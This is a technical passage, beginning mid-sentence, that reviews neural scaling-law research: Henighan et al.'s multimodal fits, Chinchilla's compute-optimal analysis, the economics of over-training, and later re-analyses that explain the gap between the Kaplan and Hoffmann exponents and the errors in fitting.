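with C in petaflop/s-days. A model that treated every colour value as equally likely would have a loss of 1,065 nats. With one petaflop/s-day of compute, the formula gives 602 + 4.2, so the model is within 1% of the estimated entropy. Henighan and colleagues concluded that models with a billion parameters describe these tiny images almost perfectly. Larger images are another matter. At 32 × 32, one petaflop/s-day leaves the loss about 440 nats above a floor of 6,806, and bringing the gap down to 1 nat would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop/s-days, more than 10²² times the compute of GPT-3.

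The claim that the model is nearly perfect depends on a very precise estimate of the floor. When the team estimated it from the law for data instead of the law for compute, they got 599 nats for the 8 × 8 images. The two estimates differ by only half a percent, but that is 3 nats, most of the 4.2 nats that supposedly separate the model from perfection.

The mathematics results show more clearly that a fitted constant need not be entropy. Each problem determines its answer, so the entropy of the answers should be zero, but the fitted loss levelled off at 0.14 nats per character on problems harder than those in training. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read molecules as text, treats the constant as a mixture of model limits, too little context, imperfect training and noise in the data. This interpretation is safer unless there is independent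 evidence about the entropy.

### A similar rule for model size

The best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate in every domain, which Henighan and colleagues had not expected. The exponents in the table lie between 0.64 and 0.75, and the team summarised them as 0.7. At that rate, a model ten times larger needs only about 2.5 times as much data. The best ratio of network width to number of layers did vary by domain, at about 5 for images and mathematics and about 100 for text.

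Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction between the data and compute laws for images that Kaplan and colleagues had found for language. They suggested that larger networks learn more efficiently from each example, until they learn as much as possible from a single pass over the data. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data curve, and the best split of compute between model size and data might change.

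The agreement on 0.7 now looks weaker because the 2020 experiments shared the flaw of using the loss partway through a long run to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025), Yan, Liang and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of size and compute. For 32 × 32 images, they found that the best model size grows as C^0.55, slower than the C^0.65 found in 2020. The exponent also rose with resolution. In their projections for image classification, ten times the compute calls for a model 2.9 times as large at 16 × 16 and 4.6 times as large at 64 × 64.

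Results from other domains are just as mixed. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) found that model size and data should grow about equally for speech. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports that the best model size grows as C^0.69, close to the 2020 figure. But a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter came within 1% of the best loss at every budget there, so the exponent makes little practical difference over the range tested.

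### Problems harder than those in training

The program that generated the mathematical problems had a difficulty setting. Henighan and colleagues trained models on levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models had lower losses on the unfamiliar levels, which might suggest that size helps a network extrapolate.

The team then found that models of different sizes did about equally well on the harder problems if they had the same training loss. Size helped because larger models had learned the training problems better. Kaplan and colleagues had found much the same with unfamiliar kinds of text.

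On two types of probability problem, which the team left out of the main trends, some larger models gave more correct answers than smaller ones but had a worse loss. This can happen when a model is very confident in its wrong answers, because the loss penalises confident errors heavily. The training set also repeated easy problems many times, so the models may have memorised some of them.

### Classification after the generative loss had nearly flattened

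Henighan and colleagues also took the models trained to predict 32 × 32 images, replaced the last layer with a classifier and trained them further on ImageNet. For comparison, they trained identical networks on ImageNet from scratch. Pretraining hardly helped the small models but greatly improved the large ones, which overfitted when trained from scratch.

The pretrained models' classification loss and error rate both fell as a power law in model size, and kept falling beyond 10 million parameters, where the pixel-prediction loss had begun to flatten. The team inferred that the last small improvements in pixel-prediction loss can contain important information about what a picture shows. Alternatively, they suggested, pretraining strongly guards against overfitting.

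The fitted law makes the first explanation plausible. As the model grows from 10 million to 400 million parameters, the predicted loss falls by only 3%, from 2.41 to 2.33 nats per token. But each image has 3,072 tokens, so the loss per image falls by about 250 nats, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 6.9 nats. A nearly flat loss curve can therefore include far more improvement than a classifier needs, though we can't tell from the total how much of it concerns the objects in the picture.

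Yan and colleagues used smaller runs to predict ImageNet classification accuracy at five times the compute. They forecast 46.39% and measured 46.41%. They also found that the best way to divide compute between data and model size depends on the goal. For filling in the missing half of an image, data should grow slightly faster than model size, whereas for classification, model size should grow faster. A model chosen for the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one for a given task.

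### Other domains and other networks

Later work in other fields has mostly found the same form, a power law that falls towards a floor. The exponents and the floor depend on the domain, how researchers encode the data, and which formula they fit.

In speech, the way recordings are encoded affects the fitted scaling law. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on units of sound extracted from recordings. Their exponents for parameters and data were about 0.25, compared with 0.35 in an earlier fit for text. When they merged the units into longer tokens, the exponents fell to about 0.15 and the loss floor fell from 1.73 to 1.42 nats per token, although the recordings were the same. The speech models' abilities also improved slowly. On a grammar test, a speech model would need about 1,400 times the compute to improve as much as a text model does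 with ten times the compute.

The formula is harder to apply to robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict how a robot's actions will change what its cameras see. Their loss is a distance between predicted and actual image features, so its floor can't be interpreted directly as entropy. They fitted several formulas to the losses of the models with up to 2 billion parameters and used each formula to predict the losses of the two largest models.

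| Formula | Floor, real robot | Floor, simulation | Prediction error, real robot | Prediction error, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law plus constant | 0.182 | 0.075 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Exponent changes with compute | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |

The second formula predicted better, and it more than doubled the estimated floor in simulation. By that estimate, more compute would improve the models only a little if the data and training method stayed the same. But Zholus and colleagues chose the formula because it worked on the two largest models, so those models are not an independent test of it. The floor changed again when the team used longer predictions and sharper images in the last phase of training, so it partly reflects the training method.

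The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of robots that learned by imitation. Their success grew roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects they had seen, but extra demonstrations soon stopped helping.

The clearest case of a network design changing the slope comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. An ordinary network has to learn this rule from examples, while an equivariant network has it built into its calculations. The compute exponent was 0.14 for the ordinary network, 0.17 and 0.26 for two designs that use geometry in increasingly elaborate ways, and 0.40 for the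 most elaborate design. Halving the error would take about 130 times the compute at the lowest exponent and 6 times at the highest.

The four designs differ in more than symmetry. Every model also had to fit on a single graphics processor, so the gap might change at larger scales. However, two further experiments suggest that the built-in geometry causes the gap. Allowing more detailed geometric features in the best design made its curve steeper, but penalising the ordinary network for breaking the symmetry did not steepen its curve. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an earlier study of speech recognition that found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, the same contrast they measured in text.

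Power laws do not always appear. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), three kinds of network learned to estimate three numerical quantities. For all three kinds, error followed a power law in the amount of data. As the networks grew, however, error on one quantity fell irregularly and fitted no power law. Error on the other two followed a power law in model size with small and medium data sets, but the fit was poor with the two largest.

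## Experiments on dividing a compute budget: Hoffmann et al. 2022

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who makes a model larger must train it on less data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger, and the largest language models of the next two years fit that pattern. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion, but their developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured the best balance between model size and data again and concluded that such models were several times too large for their compute budgets.

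Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. They took more care over the learning rate than Kaplan and colleagues had. Developers normally lower this rate during a run, and here it fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. A run stopped halfway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end there. The team found that loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, so they matched the schedule to the run's length.

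### Three estimates of the best size

In one method, the team trained four models at each size up to 10 billion parameters, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They smoothed the curves of loss against compute and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. That run gave the best model size and number of tokens for that level. Power laws fitted to these points show how model size and tokens should grow with compute.

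In another method, the team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving every model just enough tokens to use up the budget. At each budget, the final loss forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, because the models at one end are too small and the larger ones at the other end have seen too little data. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine lowest points to show how the best model size grows with compute.

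Finally, the team fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Hoffmann et al. fitted the five constants by minimising the Huber loss, which gives outlying runs less influence than squared error would. They started the search from a grid of initial guesses to avoid ending at a poor solution.

| Method | Growth of best size | Growth of data | Tokens per parameter, 10 billion parameters | Tokens per parameter, 1 trillion parameters |
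|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 21 | 21 |
| Fixed-compute profiles | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 22 | 27 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 41 | 94 |

The fixed-compute method gave similar exponents for size on two other data sets, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. All the estimates are far below the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. At large sizes, however, the formula gives a much higher data requirement than the other methods do, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later challenged that part of the work.

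### Deriving the optimum

To find the best division, replace D in the formula with C/6N, so that the loss depends only on model size:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A 1% increase in N lowers the size term by about α%. It also takes away 1% of the data, which raises the data term by about β%. At the lowest loss the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best size and quantity of data:

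N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), or about 1.34 with the published constants.

How fast N and D should grow depends only on α and β. If α and β were equal, both N and D would grow as C^0.5. They are 0.34 and 0.28, close enough that N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. The paper reports 0.46 and 0.54, presumably because it used unrounded values. Kaplan and colleagues' rule favoured model size because their exponents, 0.077 for size and 0.76 for training steps, were far apart.

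Under this fit, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model with 2.8 times the parameters on 3.5 times the data, compared with 5.4 and 1.9 times under the 2020 rule. The parameter and data terms of the loss each fall by 30%, so their sum, the reducible loss, does too. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

The three methods gave a best model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published formula gives the following losses, with the best division of Chinchilla's compute for comparison.

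| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Formula's optimum | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.108 | 0.132 | 1.93 |

Gopher's shortage of data adds nearly five times as much loss as its limited size. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which raises its loss by 0.031, but its extra training data lowers the loss by 0.088. By the same formula, a model with the ideal division of compute between parameters and data could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute.

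Hoffmann and colleagues describe the compute budgets of Gopher and Chinchilla as equal, although the estimate 6ND is 17% higher for Chinchilla. With Chinchilla trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, the budgets would match, and the predicted gap in loss would shrink by only an eighth.

Google's PaLM, released soon afterwards, has 540 billion parameters and outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks, but it took about five times the compute. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) replied that their methods predicted this result for a model of that size trained on their data, and that a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens would have used the compute better. The published formula gives a loss of 1.937 for Chinchilla, 1.925 for PaLM with its 768 billion tokens, and 1.888 for the smaller model.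 By that formula, PaLM achieved only about a quarter of the improvement over Chinchilla that the smaller model would have.

### Benchmark results

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of texts. On web pages the loss was 3.5% lower, near the 2.8% that the formula predicts for text like the training data. On books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, it was 16% lower, but on two other collections of books it was only 4% and 5% lower. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla, which was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, is more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so they put more weight on tasks where this is less of a concern.

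| Benchmark | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (facts, with 64 worked examples) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average accuracy also exceeded the 63.4% that professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Toxicity did not fall along with the loss, however. An automatic classifier found about the same level in 25,000 texts sampled from each model.

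### What one large run adds

Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as each run in the largest fixed-compute profile. Its success is good evidence that the advice to train smaller models on more data still holds at that scale. A fit to small runs could not have established this alone.

Chinchilla's result is much weaker evidence of where the optimum lies. Under the formula, its loss is only 0.007 above the lowest possible for its compute, well below the chance variation of 0.02 to 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues had seen between runs. Even training a second model with 32 billion parameters might not have shown which size was better. One run also cannot confirm an exponent, since many curves pass close to a single point.

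The two models also differed in more than how they divided compute. Chinchilla had a newer optimiser, a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training, a slightly different tokenizer and a modified mixture of data. In a test with 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and higher precision clearly lowered the loss, so some of Chinchilla's advantage probably comes from them. A smaller comparison, at 10²¹ FLOP, was cleaner because the team kept the models' proportions and training settings the same. They trained one model with 4.74 billion parameters, about the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, and one with 2.80 billion, about the size given by the envelope method. The smaller model performed better.

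The straight line is also in some doubt. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size curved slightly downwards at high compute, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

Developers usually remember the result as a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², so the best model size for a given budget is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 69 billion parameters.

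The figure of 20 tokens per parameter summarises the envelope and fixed-compute estimates, and Chinchilla itself has that ratio. The constants in the formula instead imply 93 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget and a ratio that rises with compute. Loss changes slowly around the optimal ratio, so even if the formula were exactly right, a developer using 20 tokens per parameter instead of 93 would need only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

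The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the model and the data. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) defines it for a fixed class of model and a fixed distribution of data, and newer data can change even the direction of the trend. In *Skaling* (2026), the best ratio fell as compute grew. When extrapolated tenfold beyond the data, to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' equation gave a ratio of about 380, while the study's own law and its direct estimates gave 20 to 40.

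Part of the difficulty is that the parameter and data terms are hard to separate. If every run in a sweep has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, N and D rise together, and a fit cannot show which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested 24 published designs for adequate variety in this ratio, and 13 failed.

The best division can also differ between tasks. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, fitted the same kind of formula to the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions. With their exponents, the equations above give a best model size that grows as C^0.55 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but only as C^0.37 for OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Their fits are rough, so the exact figures are unreliable.

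### Over-training for cheaper use

The 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run the finished model. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper every time someone uses it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fixed the loss and minimised the total compute over the model's lifetime:

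total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

The table applies this to models that would match Chinchilla's loss according to the published formula. It assumes that each model processes 10 trillion tokens during inference, and it gives compute in units of 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Running compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
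| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| 35 billion | 2.4 trillion | 67 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| 15 billion | 6.6 trillion | 440 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| 10 billion | 14.5 trillion | 1,400 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| 7 billion | 39.6 trillion | 5,700 | 16.6 | 1.4 | 18.0 |

A model with 15 billion parameters would need less than half the total compute of Chinchilla. Below that size, the extra training uses more compute than the smaller model saves. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla, however much data it was trained on.

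The saving depends on heavy use, which the developer has to forecast before training. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens can save 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. With only 100 billion tokens of use, the best replacement for a 7-billion-parameter model is only a little smaller, at 6 billion parameters.

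These calculations apply the formula far outside the range of the 2022 experiments, which mostly stayed below 100 tokens per parameter. To test it there, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling even at 10,000, a ratio they tried only on the smallest model. But formulas fitted to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of the extra data. The small models in the table would probably need even more tokens than it lists, which would move the real optimum towards larger models. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a scaling law meant to account for running costs needs to be fitted to runs that include over-trained models.

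According to *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, recent models as of August 2025 were trained on about 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The number of tokens per parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. These figures count only the parameters active on each token, which raises the ratio for mixture-of-experts models. For example, DBRX, a 2024 model, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, according to Tramel (2026), *synthetic pretraining tracker*. That is 91 tokens for each of its 132 billion parameters, but 333 for each of the 36 billion that are active.

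Small models tend to have the highest ratios of tokens to parameters because developers often train a whole family of models on similar amounts of text. Meta trained the Llama 3 models of 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and 210 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Some large models stay near the old rule. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* gives 26 for Nemotron-4 340B, also from 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the high ratios as a deliberate choice to get a small model that is cheap to run. The supply of text limits how high the ratios can go.

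A newer reason to over-train is that some systems try a question many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) added the number of attempts, k, to the optimisation. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute Chinchilla uses for one. If each attempt by the small model has a 10% chance of being correct, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is correct, though the user still needs some way to recognise it.

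Roberts and colleagues fitted their laws to 106 models and found that the best model was much smaller and more over-trained than the 2022 rule would give. They then trained models in the recommended over-trained range, and these beat models with ordinary ratios of data to parameters at the same inference compute. All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on simple questions, so the recommendations for budgets as large as 10²⁵ FLOP extrapolate far beyond the experiments.

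## Re-analyses of the fits, and why the 2020 and 2022 results differ

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated an exponent of 0.50. With a thousand times more compute, a developer would train a model about 150 times larger under the first estimate, but only about 32 times larger under the second. Both teams trained transformers to predict text, so the gap probably came from how they set up and measured their runs.

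To find out why the 2020 and 2022 results differ, later researchers re-analysed published results or repeated an experiment with one choice changed, and checked whether the conclusion followed from the runs. Re-analysing old data can reveal a mistake in counting or curve fitting, but finding out whether the original models were badly trained requires new runs.

### Counting parameters

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of their parameter counts, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculated how much this matters. From Hoffmann and colleagues' list of models, they estimated how the total number of parameters, N_T, depends on the number outside the embeddings, N:

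N_T = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

The cube root appears because, when a network grows with its proportions fixed, the parameter count of its layers increases with the cube of its width, while that of its embedding table increases only in proportion to the width.

They put this relation into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, left embeddings out of the compute as well, and solved for the best N at each level of compute. The result is a curve whose slope changes with size. The table gives the slope at several sizes, calculated from their equations with the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*.

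| Parameters outside the embeddings | Share of all parameters | Local exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| 2 million | 25% | 0.98 |
| 10 million | 49% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 82% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 97% | 0.53 |
| 100 billion | 99.8% | 0.51 |

Kaplan and colleagues' model sizes spanned the whole bend. Pearce and Song simulated training curves over that range and fitted a single power law, which had an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. In these runs, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out.

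The two teams' exponents for loss differ for similar reasons. Before correcting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as C^−0.057, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that the reducible loss falls as C^−0.155. When Pearce and Song simulated data from that formula, counted compute without embeddings and left out the irreducible loss, they found that loss falls as C^−0.066. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, likewise warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can shrink an exponent to less than half its true size.

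### Warm-up and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then corrected the procedure step by step. They did more than 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

| Procedure | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
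|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counts compute in the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortens the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also tunes the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On RefinedWeb, the three corrections close 38%, 31% and 31% of the gap. On OpenWebText2 they close 48%, 28% and 25%.

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by roughly 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. Warm-up is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. This was about as long as the best run for a small model, or longer, so small models needed extra data to get past it. The large fixed batch also hurt small models, because they could take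 only a few hundred steps at low compute budgets.

All three faults distort the results most for small models, which changes the slope of the fitted line. With the original procedure, the best ratio of tokens to parameters on RefinedWeb fell from 1,536 to 8 as compute grew. After the corrections, the ratio stayed between 14 and 16.

The reproduction starts from 0.84 or 0.86 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they adjusted for batch size to get the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but kept the old counting and warm-up, they got 0.72. The faults in counting and warm-up therefore explain nearly all of the published gap. Porian and colleagues report that Henighan and colleagues' experiments on images and video had the same two faults, which casts further doubt on the exponent of about 0.7 that those experiments found.

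The learning-rate schedule has little effect on the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed it for the difference in results, since Kaplan and colleagues did not shorten the schedule for shorter runs. But matching the decay to each run's length changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final value of 0.50 came from runs with no decay. Developers still have good reason to use decay because it lowers the loss, and by more at larger scale.

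Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted, whereas Porian and colleagues attribute a large share to warm-up. Porian and colleagues' account deserves more weight because their experiments used about a thousand times more compute and tested warm-up directly. Those experiments were still far smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, but extrapolating the corrected law more than 20,000-fold, to Chinchilla's compute, gives an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

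The errors distorted the law for loss against compute less than the advice on model size, partly by luck. Poor settings raised the small models' losses, while the omitted compute made those models appear to use less compute than they did. These two errors nearly cancelled, so Porian and colleagues' first and last curves of loss against compute almost coincide.

### Replicating the Chinchilla formula

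In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit behind Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which had implied a need for far more data than the Hoffmann team's other two methods. They took the data from a chart in the 2022 paper, whose file stores each training run as a separate coloured point. Each point's position gives the run's compute and model size, and its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and fitted all but five, which had very little data per parameter and unusually high losses.

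| Quantity | Original fit | Epoch AI's fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

For Gopher's compute, the new constants give a best model almost exactly like Chinchilla, with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The original constants give 59 tokens per parameter, or 93 with the rounded values printed in the paper. Even rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

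The most suspicious feature of the original fit was its precision. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. The Epoch team's 80% confidence interval is about 50 times wider. They calculate that an interval as narrow as the original would require some 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had a little over 400.

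One of the 2022 paper's lead authors traced the problem to the fitting program, which minimised the average error over the runs when it should have minimised the sum. With the Huber loss the team used, a run that misses the curve by 1% adds only about 0.00001 to the sum, so the average was tiny and the program stopped before it reached the best fit. To estimate uncertainty, the team had refitted the formula to random resamples of the runs. Those fits also stopped early, close to where they began, so their results were almost identical.

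Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, decoded the chart again with an automatic tool and also found a much wider interval, of about 0.045. This confirms the data recovery but adds no new training runs. The risk of the optimiser stopping early remains. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still writes the standard method with an average and leaves the optimiser on its default settings, which it calls common practice.

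The correction also weakens one apparent success of the original formula. The new constants predict that Chinchilla's loss is 1.3% below Gopher's, about half the gap that the original constants predict. The measured difference on web pages was 3.5%, so Chinchilla's newer optimiser and other improvements may have contributed more than the original constants implied.

### Choices that move a fit

Li and colleagues examined how much other choices can change a scaling law. They fitted laws to three sets of runs: those recovered from the Chinchilla chart, those of Porian and colleagues, and their own, which used models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The table lists their main findings, some of which come from only one or two of these sets. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

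| Choice | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Used Kaplan and colleagues' formula | The best amount of data came out as one data point |
| Learning rate | Used one rate for every model | The law changed dramatically |
| Model sizes | Kept only models up to about 100 million parameters | The best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted greatly |
| Data per parameter | Kept only ratios up to 18, or only ratios from 22 | Above 10²² FLOP, the best ratio came out below 18, or above 22 |
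| Checkpoints | Added losses from partway through training | The fit was sometimes steadier, but not reliably |
| Starting values | Started from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | The fit to the recovered data stayed close to those constants |
| Measure of error | Tried squared, absolute and Huber errors | The law changed less, but advice on data still varied widely |

A sweep that leaves out the true best ratio can evidently still produce an estimate that looks certain inside the range it covers. The starting values also affected the fit, since on the recovered data a search from 4,500 starting points found a closer fit than the search that began at the published constants.

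Kaplan and colleagues' formula is especially hard to fit. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, the optimiser left the formula's two large constants at their starting values in 183 of 900 fits and adjusted only the exponents. Readers often can't check for such problems. Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 28 describe how they fitted the curve and only 19 provide the analysis code.

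### Two curves a thousandfold further out

The table shows how much these choices can matter by comparing the predictions of the original and corrected Chinchilla fits for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Loss, original fit | Loss, Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 320 million | 2.888 | 2.892 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.2 billion | 2.281 | 2.290 |
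| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 1.983 | 2.025 |

At a billion parameters the predictions differ by 0.001, because the new fit has 0.12 more irreducible loss and 0.12 less loss from limited data. With a thousand times the compute, the data term shrinks and most of the difference in irreducible loss remains. The resulting gap of 0.042 is large enough that, by the original formula, a developer could reach a loss of 2.025 with less than half the compute in the last row.

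The difference between the two fits is clearer in the optimal model size and amount of training data. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the original constants give an optimum of 420 billion parameters and 39 trillion tokens, while the corrected ones give 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. If the corrected fit is right, training the smaller model is about as wasteful as using 30% more compute than necessary. The Epoch team's fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at this scale.

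### Broken laws and better-fitting formulas

A curve can also bend beyond the range of the data. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula in which the exponent changes smoothly from one value to another. With a single break it reads:

L(x) = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. When x is well below the break at d, the last factor is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls with exponent c₀. The exponent changes to c₀ + c₁ well above the break. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each additional factor adds another break.

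Small runs may show almost no sign of a later break. If c₁ is 0.1 and f is 0.5, the last factor lowers the reducible loss by 0.0005% at a hundredth of the break point and by 37% at a hundred times the break point. The formula can describe a bend that the data already cover, but it can't reliably locate one far beyond them. Pearce and Song's curve shows that a bend can also come purely from how researchers count parameters.

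Even without a break, the usual formula may have the wrong form. It adds separate terms for size and data, so the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much data it is trained on. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this formula often fits much worse than separate curves for size and data, each fitted with the other quantity held fixed. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D also fit better than the formula. Such a network is useful for estimating the loss between measured runs, but researchers still need a formula to predict far beyond them.

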